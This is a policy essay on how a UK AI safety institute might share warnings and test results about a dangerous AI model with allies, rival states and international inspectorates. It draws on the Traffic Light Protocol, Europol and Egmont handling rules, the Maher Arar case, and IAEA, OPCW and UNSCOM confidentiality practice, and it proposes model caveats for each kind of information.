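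The strength of a recipient's AI programme is often a reason both to send a warning and to withhold the methods. A country with strong developers can repeat a test, find flaws in it and fix vulnerable models. A country without them may be unable to exploit item B, but it may also be unable to use it for defence, and a third country could steal the item from a badly protected server.

Information security also deserves more weight than it gets in a general assessment of a country's democracy and laws. Austria, for example, was a democracy and an EU member when Russia infiltrated its intelligence service.

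A short checklist for each item could be:

1. **Use.** What could the recipient do with this item to reduce the risk?
2. **Copying.** Could its developers or armed forces use the item to build the capability?
3. **Security.** Who will read it, on which systems, and has anyone broken into them recently?
4. **People.** If the item could identify anyone, what might the recipient do to them, and would its law prevent that?
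5. **Record.** Has the recipient kept earlier promises, and can anyone independent check?
6. **Change.** What has happened since the last assessment?

The official shouldn't combine the answers into one score for the country. A bad answer on copying may rule out item B but hardly matters for the customers' names. A bad answer on people may rule out items C and D but be irrelevant to a one-sentence warning.

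#### An ally: the Netherlands

The Netherlands could use a warning to protect its hospitals and companies. Copying is a minor concern because no Dutch company builds frontier models. The country is still vital to the AI industry through ASML, which makes the machines for producing advanced chips.

Dutch security is less reassuring. The AIVD's latest annual report described Russian-linked cyberattacks on the communication channels of Dutch officials and soldiers, and a theft of police data that a Russian-linked group may have committed (Magyar Nemzet's *Holland hírszerzés* (2026)). This doesn't make the Netherlands unusual, but the official should ask which system would hold the file.

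Dutch law protects people well, but the intelligence services don't always follow it. In July 2026 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom summarised a new report by the oversight committee on how the services handle bulk datasets. The summary, *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026), says that too many people had access, and that the services kept data too long and used it for purposes the law didn't allow. Two months later the committee reported that both services were adopting AI and automated data analysis faster than the safeguards for them, according to Blik op nieuws' *CTIVD*. These findings don't concern small disclosures from allies, but they are still a reason to ask the Dutch to delete the customers' names by a certain date and keep them out of automated analysis.

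The official should be careful not to count the Netherlands' openness against it. These failings are public because an independent committee looked for them and the government let it publish. Another partner may have no published failings only because nobody has looked for them.

#### A non-ally: China

China could also act on a warning. It has millions of vulnerable computers, and its government can give orders to its AI companies. But the risk of copying is high. As AISI's comparison showed, the best Chinese open models are only months behind on cyber tasks, and item B might help their developers catch up. According to Magyar Nemzet, the AIVD says China has tried for years to use covert and illegal means to obtain the knowledge of Dutch companies and research institutes. The MIVD assesses that Chinese cyber-espionage against the Western defence industry fills gaps in China's own technology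 (Blik op nieuws' *MIVD*).

China may well be good at keeping secrets from others, which again shows why Sweden's argument about a shared interest in secrecy was inadequate. The concern here is how China itself would use the information. Its courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so they offer little protection to a person the state wants to detain. No outside inspector could check whether officials had kept a promise.

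| Item | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|
| A: the conclusion | Send it, with the model's name and a statement of accuracy | Perhaps a reduced version: the type of attack and how to defend against it |
| B: the tests | Let cleared specialists see selected tasks in the UK, if they need to check the result | Withhold |
| C: the 3 customer entries | Only customers active in the Netherlands, with a deletion date | Withhold |
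| D: the whistleblower's statement | Only reworded facts that can't identify the person | Withhold |
| E: the allied report | Only if the ally agrees | Withhold, unless the ally agrees to a safe extract |

The assessment of China would change if the dangerous model were Chinese. Suppose AISI found that an open model from a Chinese developer could attack power grids. Telling the Chinese government would reveal less, since the developer already has the model. The developer might also be the only one able to fix the next version before release. The official would still withhold the test methods if they also worked on other models. Because a rival state can sometimes prevent a disaster that no ally can, the official might accept more risk than this table allows if an attack were imminent.

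## Limiting what the recipient may pass on

Even a trustworthy recipient usually needs to pass some information on. A warning about a dangerous model does little to help Dutch hospitals if it stays in one ministry in The Hague. The official therefore has to decide in advance who else may see each item in the file and what they may use it for, and put those limits in a form that the recipient will follow.

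There are five common forms, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A request asks the recipient to be discreet. The recipient promises little or nothing in return.
2. A marking is a short label, such as NOFORN, that stands for a set of rules. An official can add one in seconds, but it works only if the recipient knows the rules and accepts them.
3. A caveat requiring prior consent spells out who may use the information and for what, and obliges the recipient to ask before going further.
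4. A treaty duty makes it a breach of international law to ignore the limit. The recipient's own courts may still not enforce it. British courts, for example, generally apply a treaty only if Parliament has made it part of domestic law.
5. Access without a copy lets the recipient read or search the information but not keep it.

Access without a copy may have no legal force, but it gives the sender the most control because the recipient has no document to forward. It particularly suits records like the customer register (item C). Financial investigators in several countries already match names privately through a system called FCInet, in which each agency sends the others filters based on the people in its investigations instead of a readable list of names (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021, *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations*). Access without a copy doesn't protect item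 A, because a visitor can memorise a one-sentence conclusion.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Computer security teams mark information with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains. Version 2.0 dates from August 2022, and INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still gives it as the current one. The rules in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* fit in a small table:

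| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

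A recipient that wants to share more widely needs the source's explicit permission. The source can also add restrictions, which recipients must follow.

Under the TLP definitions, the "clients" of a team with national responsibility include everyone it serves. If AISI sent item A to Canada's national cyber centre as TLP:AMBER, the centre could warn every Canadian hospital that needed to know, but TLP:AMBER+STRICT would prevent it from warning any of them. TLP:GREEN is riskier than it looks. Unless the source defines "community", the term means the cybersecurity and defence community, which presumably includes security staff at rival AI developers.

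The labels control who sees the information but not what they do with it. An official who received item A as TLP:RED could tell nobody and still use it to block a British company's bid for a contract. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) acknowledges that TLP isn't legally binding and commits the US government to following it only where it doesn't conflict with existing law or policy. FIRST also doesn't intend the labels to affect freedom of information laws. TLP isn't a classification scheme and sets no encryption rules, so it would be unsuitable for item E, the allied report.

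### Europol's handling codes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) also lets whoever supplies information to Europol, the EU's police agency, decide the purpose for which Europol may process it. The provider can be a country outside the EU, such as the UK. Europol must comply with any restrictions the provider sets on access, use, transfer or deletion, including any added later if the need becomes apparent.

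In practice, police officers express most of this in four codes, which Statewatch's *EU Law enforcement information exchange guidelines* (2018) quotes from an EU manual:

- H0: recipients may use the information only to prevent and combat crime.
- H1: they need the provider's permission before disclosing it in judicial proceedings.
- H2: they need the provider's permission before passing it to anyone else.
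- H3: other restrictions apply, which the provider writes out.

Separate codes for courts and for onward disclosure are useful. A British official might let French police pass a customer's name to Belgian police but not read it out in a trial, where the customer would learn how the UK found them.

Europol must tell a member state about information that concerns that state, even if the provider has forbidden it, when this is absolutely necessary to prevent an imminent threat to life. Europol must notify the provider at the same time and justify its assessment. Europol's *Relations with Partners* confirms that this is the only exception to the codes.

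Europol also gives access without handing over a copy. When police in a member state search Europol's operational analysis data, they learn only whether there is a match. The provider of the underlying information then decides whether they may see it.

AI warnings only partly fit this system, because a developer can lose control of a model without anyone committing a crime. But the codes would work just as well outside policing.

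### The Egmont Group's principles

Financial intelligence units, the national agencies that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, exchange this information through an association called the Egmont Group. The group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) bind its members. A unit may use the information it receives only for the purpose for which it was requested or provided. It needs authorisation from the unit that supplied the information before passing it to anyone else or using it for a new purpose, such as a prosecution.

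So far this resembles originator control between intelligence services. But the principles also tell the supplying unit to consent promptly and as widely as possible. It should refuse only if the new use:

- falls outside its laws on money laundering and related crimes;
- could impair a criminal investigation;
- would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person, a company or its own state;
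- would conflict with fundamental principles of its national law.

If the provider refuses to let the recipient pass the information on, it has to explain why. Unless the provider expressly refuses, the recipient may assume that it can pass the information to the authorities it named in its request. Between intelligence services, by contrast, silence is treated as a refusal.

Members added this rule in 2022 in a project to remove obstacles to information exchange. It works because the requesting unit has to say at the start who will see the answer. EU law requires member states to apply a similar rule to their units (the European Union's *Policies, Procedures and Supervision*). CFATF's *Recommendation 40* records that the global standard for financial supervisors also requires prior authorisation to pass information on.

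Assumed consent would suit item A, if the ally listed the ministries and hospitals it wanted to warn. It would be reckless for item B, the test methods, because the ally could pass attack instructions to a stranger if a single email went unanswered.

The principles also cover access through shared databases, which caveats often miss. Police in some countries can search the financial intelligence unit's database directly, so the unit must store foreign information in a way that lets them open it only in line with the supplier's consent. An AI institute has the same problem if it saves a British warning on a drive it shares with the trade ministry.

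### Two British wordings in hard cases

Two British texts limit onward disclosure in different ways. ControlAI's draft of the ASI Security Bill would have the minister require recipients, "so far as practicable", not to pass information on except for "equivalent purposes and protections". Section 114 of the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), whose restriction on recipients has been in force since January 2024, applies when Ofcom gives information to an overseas regulator that the government has listed. UK Parliament's *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* bars the recipient from using the information for another purpose or disclosing it further, except with Ofcom's consent or in accordance with a court or tribunal order.

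The bill doesn't address how a recipient may use the information. The minister wouldn't have to impose the limits on use that bind British officials, so a recipient could search a customer register for tax evaders without breaking the required promise, as long as it kept the register to itself.

The two wordings also give different answers when someone in the recipient's country demands the information:

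| Demand | ASI Security Bill | Online Safety Act, section 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | Not allowed, unless the case has an equivalent purpose and the court protects the information equally well | Allowed |
| Freedom of information request | Not allowed, because publication offers no protection | Not allowed without Ofcom's consent, unless a court or tribunal orders release |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Perhaps allowed, if the inquiry is about ASI risk and meets in private | Not allowed without Ofcom's consent |

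The bill's wording on court orders is stricter, but a foreign agency will normally obey its own courts and break the promise. The minister could also decide that a stricter promise wasn't "practicable" and accept an exception from the start. Section 114 is more realistic, but perhaps too generous. It doesn't require the order to come from a British court, and the UK Government (2024) didn't add that limit when it explained the section to Parliament. A rival company could therefore sue in the recipient's country and obtain a developer's secrets there. The section doesn't require anyone to warn Ofcom, and a duty to notify it before disclosure would give it a chance to object.

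For freedom of information requests, the recipient's law matters more than either wording. Canada's access law generally requires officials to refuse requests for information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. British law has a similar exemption, but officials must weigh it against the public interest. A written caveat helps in both countries because it is evidence that the sender expected confidentiality.

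A caveat cannot bind a foreign parliament, so if a parliamentary committee has the legal power to demand papers, the recipient can promise only to ask for a private hearing and to tell the sender in time.

Section 114 places limits directly on the foreign regulator but sets no penalty for breaching them, and a French or Australian court would not normally enforce a British statute against its own country's regulator. Ofcom would be wise to put the same limits in a written agreement.

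### The Maher Arar case

The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer whom the US sent to Syria in 2002, is the standard example of what can happen when information is shared without caveats. The Arar Commission's *Analysis and Recommendations*, which Justice Dennis O'Connor published in September 2006, gives the most detailed account. O'Connor called more than 70 officials as witnesses and obtained about 21,500 documents, but the US, Jordan and Syria declined to take part.

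#### What the police sent

After the attacks of September 2001, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) set up Project A-O Canada to investigate Abdullah Almalki, an Ottawa man it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Almalki had not been charged by the time of the report. On 12 October 2001, officers saw him meet Maher Arar at a café. The two men walked in the rain and talked for 20 minutes. Arar had also named Almalki as his emergency contact on a rental application. O'Connor accepted that these connections made Arar a "person of interest", someone the police reasonably wanted to interview as a witness. The police never considered him a suspect.

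American agencies got a different impression. In late October 2001 the unit asked US Customs to put Arar and his wife, Monia Mazigh, on a border watch list, describing them as "Islamic Extremist individuals suspected of being linked to the Al Qaeda terrorist movement". The police had no basis for describing either of them this way. In April 2002 the unit gave the Americans its entire investigative database on three compact discs. Other documents called Arar a suspect or a principal subject of the investigation, and one showed him in a diagram titled "Bin Laden's Associates: Al Qaeda Organization in Ottawa".

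The unit also gave the FBI some wrong facts. It said that Arar had been near Washington on 11 September 2001, that he had declined an interview, and that he had then suddenly left for Tunisia. He hadn't been near Washington that day. He had agreed to an interview on conditions that the police rejected, and he left five months later.

RCMP policy required officers to screen information for relevance, reliability and personal details before sharing it, and to attach a written caveat. The unit did neither when it sent the watch list request and the discs. Senior officers had agreed with the Americans to share information quickly, and passed the instructions down by word of mouth. The unit's managers took them to mean that "caveats were down". Most of the unit's officers had no experience of national security work, and headquarters barely supervised them.

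#### What happened to Arar

On 26 September 2002, US officials detained Arar in New York, where he was changing planes on his way home to Montreal. On 3 October an American agency faxed the RCMP seven questions about him. The RCMP sent an accurate reply with a caveat, saying that the unit could not link Arar to al-Qaeda. But it did not use the reply to withdraw the earlier labels or to say that the caveat also covered the earlier documents. It also included information from Canada's intelligence service without that service's consent, which broke the service's own caveat.

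On 7 October a US immigration official declared Arar a member of al-Qaeda and ordered his removal. The Americans flew him to Jordan the next day, and he was soon in Syria, where he was born. Syrian military intelligence interrogated and tortured him while its officials told Canada he wasn't in the country. He spent nearly a year in prison in degrading conditions.

O'Connor found no evidence that Canadian officials took part in the American decisions or acquiesced in them. He concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on RCMP information. He had to infer this because they gave no evidence to his inquiry, but the inference was strong. The public part of the removal order referred to information from Canada, American officials including Colin Powell later said they had relied on it, and the US never showed Canada any evidence of its own. O'Connor also found that Canadian officials had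 leaked damaging and sometimes false information about Arar to the press.

He recommended that the government assess Arar's compensation claim in light of the findings (JURIST's *Canada judge finds US Arar deportation ‘very likely’ prompted by false RCMP* (2006)). RCMP head Giuliano Zaccardelli resigned that December over his testimony to parliament about the case, according to JURIST's *Arar commission recommends review agency for Canadian RCMP* (2006). In January 2007 Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologised, and the government paid Arar C$10.5 million plus legal costs.

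The inquiry also shows that a caveat can do little once a dispute reaches the sender's or recipient's courts. O'Connor left some passages out of the Arar Commission's public *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006) for security reasons. A 2007 addendum published further information after Canada's Federal Court authorised its disclosure.

#### What a caveat would have changed

A caveat barring use of the documents in any legal proceedings without the RCMP's consent might have kept Arar out of Syria. O'Connor reasoned that the Americans would then have had to ask before using them in an immigration case. He assumed that the RCMP would have refused because of Syria's human rights record.

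That assumption seems too optimistic. The fax of 3 October gave Arar's removal from the US as one possible purpose, and the RCMP answered it because its officers expected the Americans to send him to Zurich or Canada. If the Americans had asked to use the older documents for "removal proceedings" without mentioning Syria, the RCMP might well have agreed, so requiring consent protects someone only if the request says what will happen to them.

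The RCMP's standard caveats were also too vague. One restricted a document to the receiving government's "intelligence community", at a time when more than 20 agencies and departments in Canada alone had some role in national security. The standard texts didn't mention immigration or extradition cases. O'Connor wanted caveats to name the agency that could use the information, forbid using the information in any legal proceeding without consent, and include a contact for permission requests.

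A caveat would not have corrected the false labels. The FBI could have fully complied with a caveat on a document that called Arar an extremist and still had border officers detain and question him. Fixing the labels required screening the documents beforehand or sending a correction afterwards, and the reply of 4 October was an obvious chance to send one. An official who finds that item A overstated what a model can do should likewise send a correction to everyone who received the original.

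### Enforcing the limits

States rarely sue each other over a broken caveat, because most caveats aren't treaties, international courts usually need both sides' agreement to hear a case, and the sender would have to discuss its own secrets. Domestic courts rarely help either, because foreign governments usually have immunity. In the UK, section 6 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 can make it an offence to publish certain information that the UK gave another state in confidence and that later leaked. This is useful against a person in London who publishes the information, but not against the foreign ministry that failed to protect it.

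In practice, the sanction for a recipient that breaks the limits is to share less with it. The Egmont Group has formal rules for this. Its members may refuse to give information to a unit that can't protect it or that repeatedly fails to cooperate. Significant breaches of the group's principles lead to a compliance process. In its charter, the Egmont Group (2025) calls membership a privilege that brings obligations. A unit with a bad record therefore risks its relations with every member, not just the one it let down.

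Between two governments, a threat to share less is only as strong as the sender's bargaining position. Canada depends heavily on American intelligence and could hardly stop cooperating with the US over the Arar case. *Arar*, published by the Canadian research institute IRPP, recounts that the US refused repeated Canadian requests to take him off its terrorist watch list. Sharing less also hurts the sender if both countries face the same dangerous model.

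O'Connor recommended that Canada formally object to the foreign agency and to its country's foreign minister whenever Canada learned that its information had been misused. An objection lets the sender ask what the recipient did with the information, correct mistakes in it and fix an ambiguous caveat. If the explanation is poor, the UK could stop sending copies and offer only supervised access, or withhold test methods while still sending warnings. If the UK stopped sharing altogether, the ally's hospitals would lose those warnings because of its officials' carelessness.

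All of this depends on noticing the breach. An official can give each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. This doesn't work if only a one-line conclusion leaks, and it doesn't detect a recipient that quietly uses the information for another purpose.

### A model caveat for items A and B

Suppose the UK wants to warn Canada about the model in item A and let Canadian experts check the tests in item B. The two items need different caveats. The one for item A could read:

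> TLP:AMBER. The UK government gives this warning in confidence to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The Centre may use it only to protect people and computer systems from the model named below. It may give the text below the line to organisations in Canada that need it for this purpose and agree to these terms. The Centre must ask the AISI duty officer ([telephone and email]), in writing, before giving the warning to anyone else or using it for another purpose, including any court, immigration, regulatory or trade proceedings. The request must state the likely consequences for any person or company. If the duty officer does not reply, the request is refused. If the law requires the Centre to disclose the warning, the Centre will tell the duty officer first unless the law forbids this, claim any exemption that applies, and disclose no more than it must. If there is an imminent threat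 to life, the Centre may tell the people who can prevent it what they need to know, but must inform the duty officer at the same time and explain why. The Centre will report any breach of these terms to the duty officer within 24 hours. These terms end on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the UK publishes the warning.

Each phrase is there for a reason:

- "TLP:AMBER" tells busy security staff the basic rule before they read the rest.
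- "In confidence" helps the Centre rely on Canada's exemption from freedom of information requests. The RCMP's standard wording called documents the "property" of the Canadian government, which probably adds less, because access laws usually cover whatever an agency holds.
- Naming the Centre avoids the RCMP's "intelligence community" problem. The trade ministry isn't the Centre.
- "Only to protect people and computer systems" is the limit on use that TLP and clause 35 both lack.
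- "The text below the line" refers to a tear line, with a version free of technical detail beneath it.
- "Any court, immigration, regulatory or trade proceedings" closes the gap in the Arar case.
- "Likely consequences" forces a requester to mention Syria, or a ban on the developer's product.
- "No reply means no" reverses the Egmont rule. The hospitals already have permission, so delay affects only less urgent uses.
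- The sentence about legal demands covers courts, information requests and parliaments. Unlike section 114, it gives the UK time to object.
- The exception for threats to life follows Europol's rule, including the duty to explain.
- The 24-hour deadline lets AISI warn the developer before journalists call.
- The end date reflects how quickly open models catch up. Officials are more likely to respect a limit that doesn't outlive its purpose.
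- The named contact is O'Connor's suggestion. A duty officer answers at night, which "the UK government" doesn't.

For item B, the caveat should assume that Canada gets no copy:

> TLP:RED. The UK government shows these tests in confidence to the three people named below, at AISI's office in London. They may not copy the tests or take notes away. They may use what they see only to judge whether the finding in the warning is sound. They may tell the Centre their conclusion, the model version, the number of attempts and any doubts about the method, but they may not describe the tasks. Neither they nor the Canadian government may use what they learn to build, train or improve an AI model. If anyone demands this information under the law, they will tell the contact below before answering, unless the law forbids this. These terms last until the UK government lifts them in writing. Contact: AISI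 duty officer, [telephone and email].

The phrase "the three people named below" matches TLP:RED, which covers individuals and not their employers. The list of what they may report matters as much as the prohibitions, because experts who can't tell their own government anything useful will be tempted to say too much. The words "build, train or improve an AI model" address the danger of copying, which ordinary caveats about leaks miss. Canada's institute has to ask permission if it wants to adopt the method for its own tests.

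The caveat has no exception for threats to life because people in danger need the warning, which is item A. It has no end date because the same method may work on the next model. The sentence about legal demands is still necessary because a court can't seize a document that stayed in London, but it can question the people who read it. Before the visit, AISI should also ask whether any of the visitors is about to join an AI developer and, if so, ask Canada to send someone else.

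## Giving information to international bodies

The model caveats for Canada are written for a single government that can be held to its promise. An international body has many member states, and some of its staff are on loan from those governments and will return to them. It usually has immunity from national courts, so nobody can sue it there over a leak, but those courts also can't order it to hand over its files. It can rarely act on information while keeping it secret, because if it wants members to vote for an inspection or sanctions, it has to show them why, and the accused government may be one of those members.

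Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with these problems for decades.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Most of its agreements with countries follow the model in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

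Paragraph 5 forbids the agency from publishing what it learns under an agreement or passing it to any state, organisation or person. The agency may give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors and to staff who need it for inspections, but only as much as the agency's work requires. Publishing even a summary of a country's nuclear material requires a Board decision and the country's agreement.

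Under paragraph 8, the agency may require only the minimum information consistent with its responsibilities. If a country considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to examine the drawings on its own premises. The drawings then don't have to be sent to Vienna, provided the inspectors can return to examine them again.

The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model for agreements that give inspectors wider access, also requires a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets. The Board approves this regime and reviews it periodically. The regime has to cover the handling of information, the terms on which staff work, and breaches. A country can ask for "managed access", which might mean covering a control panel, if inspectors can still find out what they came for.

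These agreements mainly protect the inspected country. If the UK gave the agency intelligence about Iran, the UK could not enforce Iran's agreement, because only Iran and the agency are parties to it. The UK would have to rely on the agency's internal rules and reputation.

#### Turning a tip into a finding

The IAEA has no spies, but its statute provides for members to send it information they think would help. In 1993 the Board saw American satellite images of sites in North Korea and asked the country to let inspectors in, but North Korea refused.

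A tip about Iran led to better evidence. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a building in Tehran. According to The Jerusalem Post (2025), the raid supplied significant portions of what the agency knows about Iran's nuclear programme. Later that year Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. The Israeli information had told them where to look, but the agency could now rely on its own laboratory results, which it could show to the Board without exposing anyone's source. (Iran attributes the particles to sabotage.)

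An AI inspectorate could use item E, the allied report on a foreign laboratory, in much the same way. The inspectorate might decide to test the laboratory's latest model because of the report. It could then give members the test result instead of the report.

#### When the accused cannot see the evidence

Inspectors can't check some tips by taking physical samples. From 2005 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to describe Iranian research on a nuclear warhead. For years the agency lacked permission to give Iran copies of much of this material, and in 2009 it reported that such restrictions were making detailed discussions with Iran harder. Iran called the documents forgeries. If a government hasn't seen a document, it can't point out a wrong date even if it is innocent, and if it is guilty it can call everything fake without having to explain any particular page.

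Information given to an international body may be forged. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States gave the IAEA letters about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The agency soon established that they were fakes, which it could do because it had the letters themselves and not just an intelligence service's summary.

The dispute with Iran resumed in 2025. On 31 May, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed Iran's past activities on the basis of "all safeguards-relevant information available to the Agency". Iran replied three days later in a note, which the IAEA circulated to all members as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran complained that the main findings came from Israel, its enemy, and that several claims were new to it. One was that Iran had produced neutron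 sources driven by explosives. Iran wrote that the agency had not discussed this claim with it or provided any supporting document.

Iran had a motive to discredit the report, but its criticism could still be right. The report also contained findings that Israel would not have welcomed. As Iran pointed out in its note, the agency had found no credible indications of a current undeclared, structured nuclear programme, and it no longer treated two of the four sites as outstanding issues. The complaint about new claims is still fair if it is accurate, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

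INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, gives an accused country only limited protection. Before the IAEA's Board reports that the agency can't rule out diversion of nuclear material, the Board must give the country "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The agreement doesn't expressly give the country a right to see the evidence. The country can take most disputes to binding arbitration, but not a dispute over this finding.

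An AI treaty could require the inspectorate to tell the accused government at least the gist of the case before making a finding. A state that won't let the inspectorate disclose even the gist of its intelligence could still offer that intelligence as a tip about where to look.

#### Iran's allegations of leaks

In 2025, Iran also alleged that the agency had passed Iranian secrets to Israel. The claims became more serious over the summer, but the published evidence for them remained thin.

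In early June Iran said it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said the information seemed to refer to Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center, according to Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. On 12 June an Iranian outlet published a first batch of the documents, which were used to accuse Grossi of cooperating with Israel. Israel Hayom, which as an Israeli newspaper is not a neutral source, found no concrete evidence in them (*Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, 2025).

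Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan then claimed that documents showed Grossi was an Israeli spy, and said he should be executed (NDTV's *France, Germany and UK condemn threats against UN nuclear watchdog head*). On 5 July Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament, said on television that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)). In September Iran broadcast a documentary that showed more of the material, including personal photographs of Grossi. The news agency AFP could not verify the documentary's claims, according to SpaceWar.

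Grossi called the accusations "lies" in November. He said the bombed sites, and much of what happened inside them, were publicly known. That point is a good answer to the charge that the agency helped Israel find its targets, but it doesn't address the scientists' names.

Israel could have learned the names in other ways. It had the stolen archive, and the UN Security Council had published some of the scientists' names on a sanctions list in 2007. In its formal letters to Grossi during the war, Iran accused him of inaction and complicity but didn't mention leaked names. The agency circulated the letters in July under the same title as the earlier note, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The omission is weak evidence, since the last letter is dated 22 June, two weeks before Rasouli's interview.

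Iran has not publicly shown that Grossi or his inspectors gave Israel any names or documents. Nobody can rule out that one employee did, and no independent investigation has published an answer.

Former Iranian foreign minister Javad Zarif made a separate complaint that doesn't depend on a leak. He said that Israel had used the agency's report as a pretext for the attack. The National (2025) reported that Grossi told Al Jazeera it was "absolutely absurd" to treat such a report as a green light. Both men could be right, because a government can use an honest report as an excuse.

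The agency's May report said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents some years before (Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025)). Iran called this slander and said the agency had presented no proof. The Wall Street Journal had reported something similar in 2022, but it relied on files from the archive that Israel stole, which Iran would also dispute.

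Leaks to the press are much better documented. In February 2026 the IAEA sent its members a confidential report that named Iran's Isfahan site as a place of interest, and journalists described the report the same day, for example in Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). Years earlier, Iran's ambassador in Vienna had complained that the agency's reports contained too much detail and reached the media before the Board declassified them. He said Iran had been raising such objections for more than two decades, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

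Leaks are to be expected with so many readers. The IAEA has about 180 members. If each had only a 0.5% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 59%. Officials should assume that anything an international body sends to all its members will reach newspapers.

The IAEA (2025) reported in September that it had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and that Iran passed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation. A year later, Grossi and an Iranian diplomat still disagreed in public about when inspectors could return to the enrichment sites (NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*). The bombing probably damaged cooperation far more than the alleged leaks did. But the allegations gave Iranian politicians another argument for keeping inspectors out, and the agency could not quickly disprove them.

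### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has more detailed rules in the Confidentiality Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The annex is part of the treaty, so all 193 member states have accepted these rules.

- **Classification.** Information is confidential if the country that it came from and concerns says so. The Director-General can also classify it if its release could damage that country or the working of the treaty. The OPCW uses three levels: restricted, protected and highly protected.
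- **Need to know.** Staff see only what their work requires. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance for information about activities on its territory.
- **Storage.** Plans and photographs that inspectors need only for one facility can stay there under lock and key. As far as possible, files in The Hague don't directly identify the facility they concern.
- **Consent.** The OPCW can release any information if the country it concerns expressly agrees. Without consent it can publish only general information, but it must routinely give all members the data they need to be assured that others are complying.
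- **Breaches.** The Director-General investigates suspected breaches and can waive an employee's immunity in serious cases. A commission settles disputes between states over confidentiality. The organisation itself isn't liable for what its staff leak.

Staff also sign secrecy agreements that expire five years after they leave. That would be too short to protect item B, the test methods, if the methods still worked on new models after five years.

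The UK used this system after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, when it invited the OPCW to take its own samples. The OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed the UK's identification of the chemical, so other states didn't have to rely on British intelligence for it. The public summary didn't name the substance, but the full report went to every member state, including Russia, which the UK blamed for the attack.

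Russia didn't accept the result. Its foreign minister cited what he said were a Swiss laboratory's confidential findings and claimed that they pointed to a different chemical. The OPCW explained that this chemical came from a control sample it had sent to check the laboratory's work. Releasing only a few confidential details can mislead people.

In the same spring, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car next to the OPCW's headquarters. Another threat came from former staff. After documents about the organisation's investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, leaked in 2019, an internal inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Their defenders saw them as whistleblowers who had exposed a flawed report. A confidentiality system works better if staff can challenge a finding internally and have someone independent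 review their objection.

### The UN inspections in Iraq

Iran's claims of spying remain unproven, but similar claims by Iraq in the 1990s turned out partly true. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid their salaries. They also lent it spy planes and gave it intelligence.

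UNSCOM needed this help because Iraq was hiding evidence. Intelligence about Iraqi imports of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, helped inspectors expose a biological weapons programme in 1995.

The inspectors later began intercepting Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was concealing its weapons. The same radio traffic could reveal the movements of the forces protecting Saddam Hussein, which interested the United States for reasons unrelated to disarmament. In early 1999 American newspapers, citing officials, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work as cover for its own eavesdropping. The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system without telling the commission's leaders.

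By then UNSCOM had left Iraq. It withdrew in December 1998, shortly before the US and the UK bombed the country, and Iraq never let it return. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees on UN salaries. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the inspectors give none in return. UNMOVIC didn't get into Iraq until November 2002, so the country went almost four years without inspections.

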